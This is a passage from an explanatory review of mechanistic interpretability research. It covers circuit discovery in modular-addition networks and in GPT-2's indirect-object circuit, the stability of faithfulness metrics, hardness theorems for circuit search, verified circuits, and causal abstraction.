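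The new account combines the two earlier descriptions. Each neuron fits both, but neither explained precisely how the neurons work together. Wu and colleagues found that the matrices rearrange a small set of points among the same positions. Their proof guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the 100 networks and took about a third as long as running every input. The account also explains why networks in the earlier work strongly preferred one of two families of equally large matrices. The preferred family needs at least 25 neurons for a complete circuit, and the other needs 100.

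The new proof guaranteed nothing for about half the networks. When the team inspected these, many lacked part of the structure that the explanation requires, so the proof had helped the team find networks it did not yet understand. A guarantee of 0% is only weak evidence against an explanation, though, because it also depends on how the explanation was translated into a proof. Wu and colleagues admit that their translation of the rival account may have been too pessimistic. They have better evidence that the earlier interventions were inconclusive. When they repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network where the rival account could not be true, the results still seemed to support it.

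The main obstacle to extending compact proofs to larger networks is that worst-case errors multiply. Gross and colleagues replaced each of several matrices with a simple approximation. The actual error was small, but the proof had to assume that the individual errors combined in the worst way, which made the guarantee useless. Their networks had one attention layer and no further neurons, and those of Wu and colleagues had one hidden layer. Wu and colleagues report that, for modular addition, Yip and colleagues (2024) explained how the neurons carry out a step that others had left as a black box, and used this explanation to bound the network's error in linear time. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs because they directly reward accuracy and simplicity, but this advantage remains limited to small networks unless someone finds a way to control the errors.

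### The six tests and the step to language models

Modular addition passes the test of precise definition, since the formula predicts every score and Zhong and colleagues could show where the formula failed. The result has also been repeated. Nanda and colleagues found their algorithm in four more networks trained with new seeds, though each network used a different set of three or four frequencies. Other teams have found the same mathematics in different settings. For example, *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same products of sines and cosines in a network that receives two numbers as images and draws the answer.

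There is also some evidence from null models. A network trained without weight decay memorised its pairs and never learned to add. Its excluded loss did not rise, so the measure gave no false positive. The interventions on the shuffling networks failed the equivalent test. The explanation correctly predicts the effects of ablations, and for shuffling it gives a guarantee faster than running every input.

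Proof is the weakest part of the work on modular addition. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that a network whose weights are suitable random waves adds correctly with probability approaching 1 as the number of neurons grows. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) explains how a network's random starting weights determine which frequencies it ends up with. These theorems cover the algorithm and how networks learn it, but they don't guarantee that a researcher who analyses another network will find the right explanation.

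Language models lack several conditions that made this success possible. A researcher can run this network on all 12,769 sums, but a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 words has about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-word inputs. Nanda and colleagues needed a lot of manual work to explain one circuit, and they expect larger models to have many more. The result also depended on how they trained the network. When they used dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, the stored input values no longer concentrated on a few frequencies. With the mildest dropout, the formula explained only 71–74% of the variance in the scores.

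The researchers also knew which mathematics to look for. An earlier team that trained transformers on modular multiplication saw every frequency in use and no clear pattern. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) found the pattern by relabelling the numbers. Modulo 5, the numbers 1, 2, 4 and 3 are successive powers of 2, so multiplying them means adding their exponents, which the network can do on a circle. Mathematicians had known this relabelling for centuries, but nobody has a comparable one for studying how a language model detects sarcasm.

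## The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2: a language-model mechanism tested again

Researchers have made more progress on language-model behaviours much simpler than detecting sarcasm. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, the smallest version of a language model OpenAI released in 2019, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. They found a circuit for this task, meaning a subset of the model's components that carries it out. Several teams have since retested the circuit.

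A language model gives every possible next word a score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. Wang and colleagues subtracted the logit of the wrong name from the logit of the right one. This logit difference averaged 3.56 across 100,000 sentences built from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. A difference of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as likely as "John". The right name had the higher logit in 99.3% of the sentences.

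### Twenty-six attention heads

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers. The team worked backwards from the output to find which ones matter, using a form of activation patching. They replaced a head's activation with its value from a sentence containing three different names, but only along the path to one later component, and measured how far the logit difference fell. After finding the heads that directly affected the output, they looked for the heads that influenced those, and so on.

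They ended up with 26 heads, which together find the names in the sentence, rule out the one that appears twice and output the other:

| Class | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token | 3 | At the second "John", find the first |
| Previous-token | 2 | Mark "went" as the word that follows "John" |
| Induction | 4 | At the second "John", find the marked word "went" |
| S-inhibition (S for subject) | 4 | At the last word, "to", steer the name movers away from "John" |
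| Name mover | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Attend to "Mary" but lower its logit |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Take over if the name movers stop working |

The S-inhibition heads could be passing on the repeated name or its position in the sentence. To separate the two, the team patched in these heads' activations from altered sentences. Reversing the name signal lowered the logit difference from 3.55 to 1.77, and reversing the position signal lowered it to −0.99. Reversing both lowered it to −3.16, so the model preferred "John" almost as strongly as it had preferred "Mary". The heads therefore carry both signals, and the position signal has the larger effect.

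The account leaves out the layers of neurons between the attention layers. The model could usually do the task with any one of them switched off, but it failed when the team switched off all but the first. These layers must therefore contribute something that the account doesn't explain.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues tested the circuit against three criteria. To test faithfulness, they ablated every head outside the circuit by replacing its activation with its average over sentences with three unrelated names. This removes information about who is giving and who is receiving but keeps the information that a name comes next. The circuit alone reached a logit difference of about 3.1, 87% of the full model's.

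A circuit is complete if it and the full model still behave alike after both lose the same heads. For example, a circuit that left out the backup heads would fail once the name movers were removed, while the full model would still work. The 26-head circuit did well when the team removed random sets of heads or whole classes. But when they searched for the set whose removal would create the largest gap between the circuit and the model, they found one that left their logit differences 3.09 apart, almost as much as the original logit difference. The sets found this way mixed heads from several classes, and the team could not interpret most of them.

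The minimality test requires every head to change the result in at least one situation, such as when the rest of its class is missing. Every head passed, but some changed the result by only about 1% of the original logit difference.

A simpler circuit, with half as many heads and no negative or backup name movers, was more faithful than the full 26-head circuit. Its logit difference was 0.1 away from the model's, compared with 0.46 for the full circuit. It was clearly less complete when the team removed random sets of heads or whole classes of them, though both circuits failed when the team searched for damaging sets. Someone judging by faithfulness alone would have chosen the worse explanation.

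The circuit also led to a correct prediction. If the model rules out whichever name appears twice, repeating both names should cause errors. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the final sentence, and the model chose the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. Inserting a sentence about John instead lowered the error rate to 0.4%, so the extra text alone did not cause the errors. They concede that someone could have thought of this trick without knowing the circuit.

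### Automated search

The original analysis took a lot of manual work. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the search with an algorithm called ACDC. It treats the model as a network of connections between components, about 33,000 in GPT-2 small, and proceeds as follows:

1. Start with the whole model and go through its components from the output back to the input.
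2. For each connection into a component, replace the value it carries with the value from an altered sentence.
3. Measure how much further this moves the predicted probabilities from those of the original model.
4. If the change is below a chosen threshold, delete the connection permanently. Otherwise restore it.

The connections that remain form the circuit. Because ACDC never reconsiders a deletion, the order can matter. Suppose that either of two heads is enough for a task. ACDC deletes the connection from whichever head it tries first, because the other still does the job, and then has to keep the other. The result looks like a circuit with one essential head. (The next section covers why such searches can miss the smallest circuit.)

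On 50 sentences from one template, ACDC took eight minutes to return a circuit with nine heads, all among the 26. It missed the negative name movers, and Conmy and colleagues explain that methods which optimise a single measure tend to miss components that work against the right answer. With a much lower threshold, ACDC found them, along with many heads that Wang and colleagues had not reported. The extra heads could be errors by ACDC or omissions from the original circuit. The comparison can't show which, because it treats the hand-found circuit as correct.

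ACDC's results also depended heavily on its settings. Conmy and colleagues scored how well it separated the connections in the hand-found circuit from the rest, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. ACDC scored 0.87 with the settings above, 0.59 when it optimised the logit difference instead of the probabilities, and 0.54 when it replaced values with zero.

ACDC is slow because it reruns the model for every connection. Faster methods use gradients to estimate the effects of all connections together, but it is unclear how well they work. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared ACDC with one fast method, EAP-IG, in models with more than 160 million weights. EAP-IG's circuits recovered only 2–15% of the full model's accuracy, while ACDC circuits of the same size recovered 79–99%. EAP-IG ranks each connection separately, so the ones it selects may not link up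 into a working circuit.

Results from the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark are more favourable to fast methods. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues introduced it in 2025 to compare methods on the same four tasks, including the indirect-object one, and five models. Gradient-based methods and methods that learn which connections to switch off did best at finding circuits. The benchmark and *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* used different tasks and measures, so neither ranking is likely to hold everywhere. For larger models, some AI companies use attribution graphs, which a later section covers.

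### How the score depends on the ablation

The original faithfulness score of 87% depends on how the team ablated the rest of the model. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, varied the ablation method one choice at a time. Scores were substantially higher when they ablated connections instead of whole heads. Scores fell when they took replacement values from a single other sentence instead of an average, and also when they ablated heads at every word instead of only where the circuit doesn't use them. Some combinations scored above 100%, meaning that the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did, and others scored below zero, meaning that it favoured the wrong name. The version that best matched the original hypothesis had a median score well above 100%.

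The circuit's score also depends on whether researchers average across sentences before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 on one sentence and 0.5 on another, while the circuit's is 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 89%. Calculating a percentage for each sentence first gives 75% and 200%, which average 138%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores by calculating the percentages first. Scores for individual sentences also varied widely, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent, so the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual sentences.

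Miller and colleagues explain part of this with tiny networks whose circuits are known because researchers converted programs into their weights. In one of these networks, a connection matters only because it carries each symbol's position. The positions are the same for every input, so replacing the connection's value with one from another input changes nothing, and the connection appears irrelevant. Replacing the value with zero removes the position information, so the connection appears essential. ACDC had done badly on this network in the earlier comparison, but it recovered the circuit perfectly once the correct answer was defined with the same kind of ablation that it used. A circuit is therefore well defined only for a given ablation, and the right ablation depends on the question. Miller and colleagues recommend replacing values with zeros to include the mechanism that makes the model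 predict a name, and with averages to study only which name it predicts.

### Hypothesis tests and resampling

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, replaced the percentage with three pass-or-fail tests:

- Equivalence: on a random sentence, the circuit and the full model should be equally likely to outperform each other.
- Independence: after the circuit is gone, what the rest of the model does on the task should be unrelated to how the full model performs.
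- Minimality: removing any connection should matter more than removing a random connection that the team has added to the circuit.

They applied the tests to six published circuits. Two were converted programs of the kind just described, and four came from trained models:

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two converted programs | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction (continuing a repeated sequence) | Fail | Pass | Pass |
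| Completing Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Predicting a later year | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Indirect object | Fail | Fail | Fail |

These tests are strict: a circuit that consistently reaches 87% of the model's logit difference would fail the equivalence test, although it captures most of the behaviour. Failing the minimality test does not contradict the original result either, because Wang and colleagues tested heads in the situations where each mattered most, while Shi and colleagues tested single connections. Shi and colleagues also found that the circuits from trained models were far from random selections of components. Passing a test means only that it gave no evidence against the circuit. Still, the results rule out the strongest claim about the indirect-object circuit, that it contains everything the model uses for the task and nothing else.

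In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) tested whether a search would find the same circuit again with different sentences. They treated the sentences as a sample and the circuit as an estimate from it. They drew 100 new samples from each dataset, allowing repeats, and ran the whole search on each. They also varied the wording, the ablation and the search settings. They ran these experiments on the indirect-object task and two others, in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 with about a billion weights.

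The circuits differed greatly under almost every kind of variation. Part of the problem arises before the search. Méloux and colleagues calculated the exact effect of each connection in GPT-2 small, one indirect-object sentence at a time, and found that it varied a lot between sentences. The search then applies a cut-off, so a small change in a connection's average effect can add it to the circuit or remove it. The fast gradient-based methods introduce further errors.

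This is strong evidence against drawing strong conclusions from a single circuit found by an automated method. It bears less directly on the seven classes of heads, which Wang and colleagues found by hand and tested in other ways. Different circuits can also reproduce the same behaviour, as a later section discusses. Méloux and colleagues recommend that researchers resample routinely and report how stable their circuits are.

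### Self-repair and a patching illusion

Wang and colleagues found the backup heads by accident. They had switched off all three name movers to check for copies they had missed, and the logit difference fell by only 5%. Heads that had previously contributed little now supplied the answer. This is an instance of the hydra effect mentioned in the first section.

The team suspected that GPT-2 had learned to compensate for ablated components because it was trained with dropout. Dropout can't be the whole explanation, because *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz et al., 2023) found similar self-repair in language models trained without it. In those models, later layers compensated when an attention layer was ablated.

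Self-repair can hide a component's importance, but patching can also make an unimportant component look important. Researchers often patch a combination of several neurons' activations, because a model may spread information over many neurons. Such a patch can change the output through a dormant pathway that the model was not using, according to the summary of Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026).

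The film network from the first section can show how. Its score is A − B, and neuron C, which counts opinion words, has no effect. The warm review has A = 2, B = 0 and C = 4. A second review has five praising words and one complaining word, so A = 4, B = 0 and C = 6. Suppose we patch only the combination C − B in the warm review, raising it from 4 to the second review's value of 6. The smallest change that does this raises C by 1 and lowers B by 1. The warm review's score then rises from 2 to 3, halfway to the second review's score of 4. The network uses only A to distinguish these reviews, but the patch makes it seem to store the difference in C − B. This happens because the difference in C, which has no effect on the score, makes the patch change B, which does affect the score but is inactive in both reviews.

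Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) replied that the definition of an illusion was too broad, because some intuitive and desirable explanations also fit it. They attributed the illusions Makelov and colleagues found in practice to how that team had trained and evaluated its patches. They were defending distributed alignment search, a method that learns which combination of activations to patch. In the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, this method was the best at locating a given variable inside a model, while features from sparse autoencoders did no better than ordinary neurons. The benchmark shows that the method is useful, but a changed output still doesn't prove that the model normally uses the patched pathway.

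### A stress test of attention-head roles

In June 2026 Quirke tested whether the usual evidence for a head's role is enough. Researchers commonly show that ablating a head damages a behaviour, that a probe can read the relevant information from its activation, and that restoring the activation repairs the damage. Quirke added a harder test, in which moving the activation into a different prompt should make the model carry out the original prompt's operation. The experiments used three models with 7–8 billion weights and five kinds of task, such as arithmetic and comparing numbers.

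One attention head in Qwen2.5 seemed important for adding and subtracting clock times. Restoring its activation in the prompt repaired 82% of the damage from ablating it. Moving its activation from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt raised the log-probability of the addition prompt's answer by 1.21, but the increase was larger, at 1.34, when both prompts asked for the same operation. The activation was therefore carrying general context between prompts rather than an instruction to add.

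Quirke reports eight heads or groups of heads whose activations repaired the damage in this way, and none passed the transfer test. The full test covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task, and the method may not have been able to detect a transferable operation. It recovered a known task signal in Qwen that raised success from 27% to 80% when the prompt left the task open, but had no effect when the prompt specified a different task. The study therefore shows that the three usual kinds of evidence don't establish a transferable role, but it doesn't rule one out.

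By this standard, the S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 have better support than most, because inserting activations from altered sentences reversed the model's answer. But that experiment used only the same few sentence templates.

### Induction heads

Researchers have found the induction head more consistently across models than any other component. Given "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs", an induction head finds the "ley" that followed the earlier "Durs" and raises the probability that "ley" comes next. It depends on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, which records at each word piece which one came before it. Both kinds of head appear in the indirect-object circuit. Wang and colleagues checked them on repeated sequences of random word pieces, where the model could not rely on grammar or meaning.

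*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) reviews replications by other teams, who found heads that behave this way in models of various sizes. The heads appear at similar relative depths, are always paired with previous-token heads, and emerge at similar points in training. Trott suggests that they recur because they follow directly from the training task. Noticing that a sequence has occurred before is an obvious way to predict the next word, whereas "indirect object" is a category that people applied to the model.

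Trott also tested how consistently models learn to attend to the previous word piece, using nine random seeds of each of four Pythia research models with 14 million to 410 million weights. In all four sizes, this kind of attention emerged after about 1,000 training steps, and a single curve explained 95% of the variation over training. Larger models developed it earlier and more strongly. The heads' positions varied much more between seeds, so the finding that a previous-token head forms early in training holds across many networks, but its exact position, such as head 11 in layer 4, does not. Trott measured only where the heads attend, which does not prove what they do.

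Findings about what a head contributes to the rest of the model are harder to reproduce. In GPT-2's indirect-object circuit, the induction heads mainly signal where the repeated name first occurred, instead of copying the word that followed it. Researchers still disagree about how far induction heads explain in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a new task from examples in its prompt.

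## Theorems on how hard it is to find circuits

ACDC, the automated search described in the last section, can miss the smallest circuit because it never reconsiders a deletion. A cleverer search might do better, but *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) proves that for many kinds of circuit, no fast search can succeed on every network, assuming a conjecture that most computer scientists accept. The position paper in the first section proposes combining such theorems with experiments.

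The theorems are about multi-layer perceptrons, which have layers of ordinary neurons and no attention heads. The film network is a tiny example.

### Sufficient, minimal, necessary and patched circuits

In this work a circuit is a set of neurons together with the connections among them. The main kinds are:

- A sufficient circuit gives the same output as the full network when every neuron outside it is removed.
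- A minimal sufficient circuit contains no smaller sufficient circuit. The network may still have a smaller one elsewhere.
- A necessary circuit shares at least one neuron with every sufficient circuit, so ablating all of it breaks every one of them.
- A patched circuit is a set of neurons that can carry one input's result into runs on other inputs. Copying its activations from the first input makes the network give the first input's output.

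Each kind of circuit can be local, meaning it only has to work on inputs the researcher specifies, or global, meaning it has to work on every possible input.

The warm review in the film network had A = 2, B = 0 and C = 4, and the score is A − B. Neuron A alone gives the right score of 2, so it is a local sufficient circuit for this review. It is minimal, and it is necessary because no set without A gives a score of 2. A and C together are sufficient but not minimal. A global sufficient circuit needs both A and B, since A alone would give the hostile review a score of 0 instead of −3. A and B also form a patched circuit, because copying both from the hostile review into the warm one produces −3, whereas copying only B produces −1.

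### From counting subsets to a proof

The film network has three neurons and therefore eight possible subsets, so anyone can check them all. Each additional neuron doubles the number of subsets. A network with 40 neurons has about 1.1 trillion, and one with 60 has about a million times more. At a billion checks per second, searching every subset would take 18 minutes for the 40-neuron network and more than 36 years for the 60-neuron network.

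These counts illustrate the difficulty but don't prove it, because a method might not need to check every subset. The Shapley formula, for example, sums over every set of inputs, but for a linear model such as p − n, each score is the input's weight times the difference between the input's value and its reference value. Nobody knows a comparable shortcut for neural networks in general.

To prove that a problem is hard, computer scientists usually show that a fast method for it would also solve another problem that they already know to be hard. Adolfi and colleagues did this for sufficient circuits with the clique problem. A clique is a group of people who all know one another, and nobody has a fast method that can tell, for every social network, whether it contains a clique of a given size. To look for a clique of four, we can build a neural network as follows:

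1. An input neuron activates one neuron for each person.
2. Each pair of people who know each other has its own neuron, which activates only if both of their neurons are active.
3. The output is 1 if at least six pair neurons are active, because four people form six pairs.

The full network outputs 1 if at least six pairs know each other. A sufficient circuit with at most 12 neurons must contain the input, the output and at least six pair neurons, which leaves room for neurons for at most four people. Four people can activate six pair neurons only if they all know one another. Such a circuit therefore exists exactly when there is a four-person clique, so a fast method for finding small circuits would also find cliques.

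"Fast" here means in polynomial time, where the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the network's size. The class NP contains the problems for which a computer can check a proposed answer in polynomial time. Finding a local sufficient circuit below a size limit is in NP, because checking a candidate only requires running it on the given input. The problem is also NP-complete, meaning it is at least as hard as every other problem in NP. A fast method for any NP-complete problem would give a fast method for all of them. Most computer scientists think no such method exists, but nobody has proved it.

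The global version is harder because even checking a candidate circuit is difficult. The circuit has to match the network on every combination of input values, and 30 yes-or-no inputs already have about a billion combinations. Deciding whether such a circuit exists is Sigma-2-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems in Sigma-2, a class one level above NP.

The difference between the two levels affects which software researchers can use. Researchers can efficiently translate any NP-complete problem into satisfiability, the problem of whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. Good software exists for satisfiability, and Adolfi and colleagues suggest using it for local circuits. The global problem has no such efficient translation unless the two levels turn out to be the same.

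### Restrictions and approximations

The problem is no easier for shallow networks, because the clique network has four layers, one input, one output and connections of strength 1, however many people it represents.

A problem that is hard in general can still be manageable when some feature of it stays small. Computer scientists call it fixed-parameter tractable if the number of steps grows very fast only with that feature. For example, if finding a circuit of k neurons in a network of n neurons took 2ᵏ × n steps, a search with k = 10 and n = 1 million would take about a billion steps, which a computer can do in seconds. Checking every set of ten neurons would take more than 10⁵³ checks. The clique proof makes it very unlikely that circuit search is fixed-parameter tractable, even if the depth, the number of inputs and outputs, the largest weight and the size of the circuit all stay small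 together. Limiting both the depth and the width of the network helps, but only because this limits the total number of neurons.

Adolfi and colleagues also prove that five kinds of approximation are ruled out for the hard versions of sufficient, necessary and patched circuits. The first guarantees a circuit at most a fixed number of neurons larger than the smallest. The second gets within any percentage of the smallest size that the user chooses, but takes more computing time as that percentage shrinks. The other three allow some chance of a wrong answer or a long wait. Ruling out the second kind does not by itself rule out a looser guarantee, such as a circuit at most twice the smallest size, but for necessary circuits the proof excludes every guarantee of that form too.

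The main results are:

| Problem | On given inputs | On all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient circuit below a size limit | NP-complete | Sigma-2-complete |
| The same, with a shallow network | Still hard | Still hard |
| Minimal sufficient circuit below a size limit | NP-complete | At least as hard as NP |
| Minimal sufficient circuit of any size | Open | Open |
| Small set of neurons whose ablation changes the output | NP-complete | At least as hard as NP |
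| Patched circuit below a size limit | NP-complete | At least as hard as NP |
| Necessary circuit below a size limit | At least as hard as NP | At least as hard as NP |
| Quasi-minimal sufficient circuit | Polynomial time | Open |

Counting the sufficient circuits in a network is also intractable. The count would be useful because a heuristic (a method that often works but has no guarantee) is more likely to find a good circuit if there are many.

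### Quasi-minimal circuits

The last row of the table describes a quasi-minimal circuit, which a fast search can always find. It is a sufficient circuit with at least one known breaking point, a neuron whose removal changes the circuit's output. The other neurons in it may be superfluous. Ramaswamy used a similar idea in 2019 in work on biological neural circuits.

The search deletes neurons one by one, in any order, until the behaviour breaks. This must happen at some point, because the full network gives the right output and a network with no neurons left does not. The circuit just before the break is quasi-minimal, and the neuron whose deletion caused the break is its breaking point. For a network of 1,000 neurons, this takes at most 1,000 tests. A faster version needs only about ten. It deletes the first 500 neurons at once, then tries deleting the first 750 if the behaviour survived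 or the first 250 if it didn't, and keeps halving the interval.

In the film network, the size of the circuit that the search finds depends on the order in which it deletes neurons. On the warm review, deleting C and then B leaves the score at 2, but deleting A as well breaks the behaviour, so the search returns A alone, the smallest possible circuit. If the search deletes A first, the behaviour breaks immediately and the search returns the whole network, even though B and C aren't needed for this review. A good rule for choosing the order, perhaps one based on gradients, can make a small circuit more likely but can't guarantee one.

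Adolfi and colleagues use this result to explain why heuristics for finding circuits have had mixed success. ACDC runs in polynomial time, so it is unlikely to solve the problems they proved hard, but it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits. These can do some of what an ideal circuit does, which would explain why ACDC often gives interesting results. It would also explain the common complaints that circuits fail on inputs outside the test set, contain superfluous parts, and vary in quality between tasks and settings. They cite, among other evidence, tests by Shi and colleagues in which circuits from trained models had very uneven results.

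This account is plausible but explains less than it seems to, because ACDC continues after the first break and can end up with a much better circuit than the quasi-minimal guarantee requires. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) shows that a search can repeat its passes until deleting any single remaining component would break the circuit. For n components this takes at most roughly n² tests, which is still polynomial. The hardness theorem for minimal circuits applies when circuit size is also limited, and the table lists the version without a size limit as open.

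The other two complaints also have simpler explanations. A search that tests 50 sentences has no information about the rest, so its circuit may fail on them however much computing time the search had. The theorem also rules out a fast way to check a circuit on every possible input. Miller and colleagues traced much of the variation between settings to the choice of ablation, which changes the problem the search solves.

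### Worst cases and trained networks

A hardness theorem rules out a fast method that works on every network, but it doesn't show how many networks are hard. Adolfi and colleagues designed the clique network for a proof, and training might never produce anything like it. Satisfiability is NP-complete, yet software for solving it works reasonably well on many practical problems.

Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks might have a structure that makes circuits easy to find, and that general heuristics could then work well. But they say the evidence so far "speaks against this", because the heuristics often return circuits that are unfaithful or larger than necessary. They add that people often overestimate how well heuristics can do on intractable problems. They want researchers to describe any helpful structure explicitly, so that someone can design an algorithm that uses it and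 has a guarantee.

They also point out a possible drawback when a network contains many circuits that can each do the same job. A search is more likely to find one of them, but the circuits are then competing explanations of the same behaviour, and the search gives no reason to prefer the one it found.

The evidence for their reply is indirect, because a poor circuit might be due to a hard search problem, an unsuitable ablation, too few test sentences, or a network that has no small circuit for the task. A better test would be to use an exact method to find the smallest circuit in each of several trained networks of increasing size, and measure how fast the required computation grows and how far the heuristics fall short.

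The theorems also differ from ordinary practice by requiring the circuit to reproduce the network's output exactly. Wang and colleagues, for example, accepted a circuit that recovered 87% of the logit difference. Adolfi and colleagues suggest approximate outputs as a topic for further work, so some looser problem may be tractable. The theorems also treat each neuron as a separate unit, which makes them relevant to searches for circuits of neurons in a transformer's multi-layer perceptrons, but less relevant to a search among the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small.

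### Circuits with guarantees

Complexity theorists studied explanations based on a model's inputs before they turned to circuits. One such explanation is a sufficient reason, a set of input values that fixes the decision whatever the other inputs are. For a rejected loan applicant, it might be her income and existing debt, if no change to her other details would have led to approval. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compared how hard it is to answer questions about inputs for multi-layer perceptrons and for simpler models. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (Bassan, Amir and Katz, 2024) extended this to explanations of a single decision and explanations that cover all inputs. Adolfi and colleagues adapted that distinction for circuits. They also used their techniques to strengthen the earlier results, showing that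 finding a small sufficient reason is hard even in a network with one hidden layer.

Because exact explanations are often intractable to compute, much of the research on input explanations with guarantees has studied simpler models, such as decision trees and linear models. Some researchers have extended it to small neural networks using verifiers, which are programs that try to prove that a network has a given behavior for every input in a range. Hadad and colleagues applied verifiers to circuits.

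Their method starts with the whole network and tries to delete one component at a time. Before each deletion, it runs the candidate circuit and the full network side by side on the same input. The verifier then tries to prove that the two outputs differ by no more than a set tolerance for every input close to some chosen images. The method deletes the component only if the proof succeeds. The result covers infinitely many inputs, more than a local circuit does, but they are all close to the chosen images, so it is far from global.

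The team compared these circuits with ones from the same search when it only tested the chosen images. Each circuit covered a batch of three images. The components were neurons in the digit network and convolutional filters in the others:

| Network | Components | Kept by ordinary search | Ordinary circuits within tolerance | Kept with proof | Time with proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft taxiing | 8 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |
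| Handwritten digits | 31 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 48 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Small photographs | 72 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |

The ordinary search took less than a third of a second on average, but most of its circuits went outside the tolerance for some nearby input. Every circuit with a proof stayed within it, as it had to, because the method only accepts deletions that it can prove safe. The guarantee required only a few extra components, which is the useful finding. It was fairly loose, though, since it allowed the score for the correct class to differ from the full network's by up to 2 on digits and photographs, and by up to 5 on traffic signs.

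Wider ranges of input required many more components. The certified circuits kept about half of the 31 neurons when each pixel of a digit could change by 0.01, and nearly 29 when each pixel could change by 0.05. The larger circuits took 28 minutes to find. A circuit that contains almost the whole network explains very little, so extending a guarantee to more inputs makes the circuit less useful as a simplification of the network.

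Hadad and colleagues also certified circuits against a range of replacement values for the removed components, instead of the single value that ablation normally uses. This partly addresses the problem that a circuit's score depends on the ablation. Between 33% and 63% of the circuits found by replacing components with zeros or averages stayed within the tolerance over the full range. These percentages exclude cases where the verifier ran out of time, which made up 31% of cases for the photograph network. The certified circuits for that network took 90 minutes each and kept about 66 of its 72 filters.

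The same work gives conditions under which one-by-one deletion finds a truly minimal circuit. Without such conditions, the method can fail because components can cancel each other. For example, suppose three neurons each output the positive input x, and the network outputs the first minus the second plus the third. The full output is x. Removing the first or third neuron gives 0 and removing the second gives 2x, so every neuron looks essential. But removing the first two together leaves the third, which still gives x, so a search that deletes one neuron at a time misses this smaller circuit.

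This can't happen if adding a component to a faithful circuit always leaves it faithful. Hadad and colleagues call a faithfulness test with this property monotonic, and prove that a single pass of deletions using such a test returns a minimal circuit. Ordinary ablation with zeros is not monotonic, as the three neurons show. A test that certifies the circuit for a range of inputs and a range of replacement values together is monotonic if the range of replacement values includes everything the inputs can produce, and if every combination of activations from different inputs within that range is itself possible.

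Even a minimal circuit may not be the smallest faithful circuit in the network. To find the smallest, the team used sets of components whose removal breaks the network, which play the same role as the necessary circuits defined above. Every faithful circuit must keep at least one component from each of these sets. If the test is monotonic, the smallest selection that includes at least one component from every set is the smallest faithful circuit. Finding that selection is also NP-complete, but existing software can often find it.

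The team tried this on 50 images of digits and listed only the breaking sets with up to three neurons. An incomplete list still gives a lower limit on the size of the smallest circuit. In some runs, the fast method of deleting neurons one by one produced a circuit of exactly that size, which proves that no smaller circuit exists. This is a small piece of evidence that finding circuits in trained networks can be easier than in the worst case, though the network had only 31 neurons.

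This method can't yet certify circuits in larger networks, mainly because verification itself is NP-hard. Verifiers can now handle some image networks with around a million weights, but transformers are still very difficult for them. GPT-2 small is a transformer with more than 100 million weights, so researchers can't yet use the method to certify its indirect-object circuit.

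## Whether a network has one correct explanation

A proof can guarantee that a circuit behaves like the full network, but a different circuit might have the same guarantee. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the available evidence fits only one value of it. By analogy, an explanation is identifiable if no other explanation passes the same tests. Researchers usually assume that explanations are identifiable, for example when they write about discovering "the circuit" for a task.

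### Matching an algorithm to a network

We need to define a correct explanation before we can count how many a network has. In the theory of causal abstraction, a simple algorithm explains a network if matching interventions on the two always give matching outputs. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) offers this theory as a foundation for mechanistic interpretability and describes activation patching, circuit analysis and sparse autoencoders in its terms. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) points out that, in practice, researchers studying large language models aim for an approximate match.

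The usual test is an interchange intervention, which needs two inputs, a base and a source. The researcher runs the algorithm on the source, records the value of one variable, and then runs the algorithm on the base with that variable set to the recorded value. The researcher does the same in the network with the activations that supposedly hold the variable. This second step is activation patching, with the algorithm's output as the predicted result. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of base-source pairs for which the algorithm and the network give the same output.

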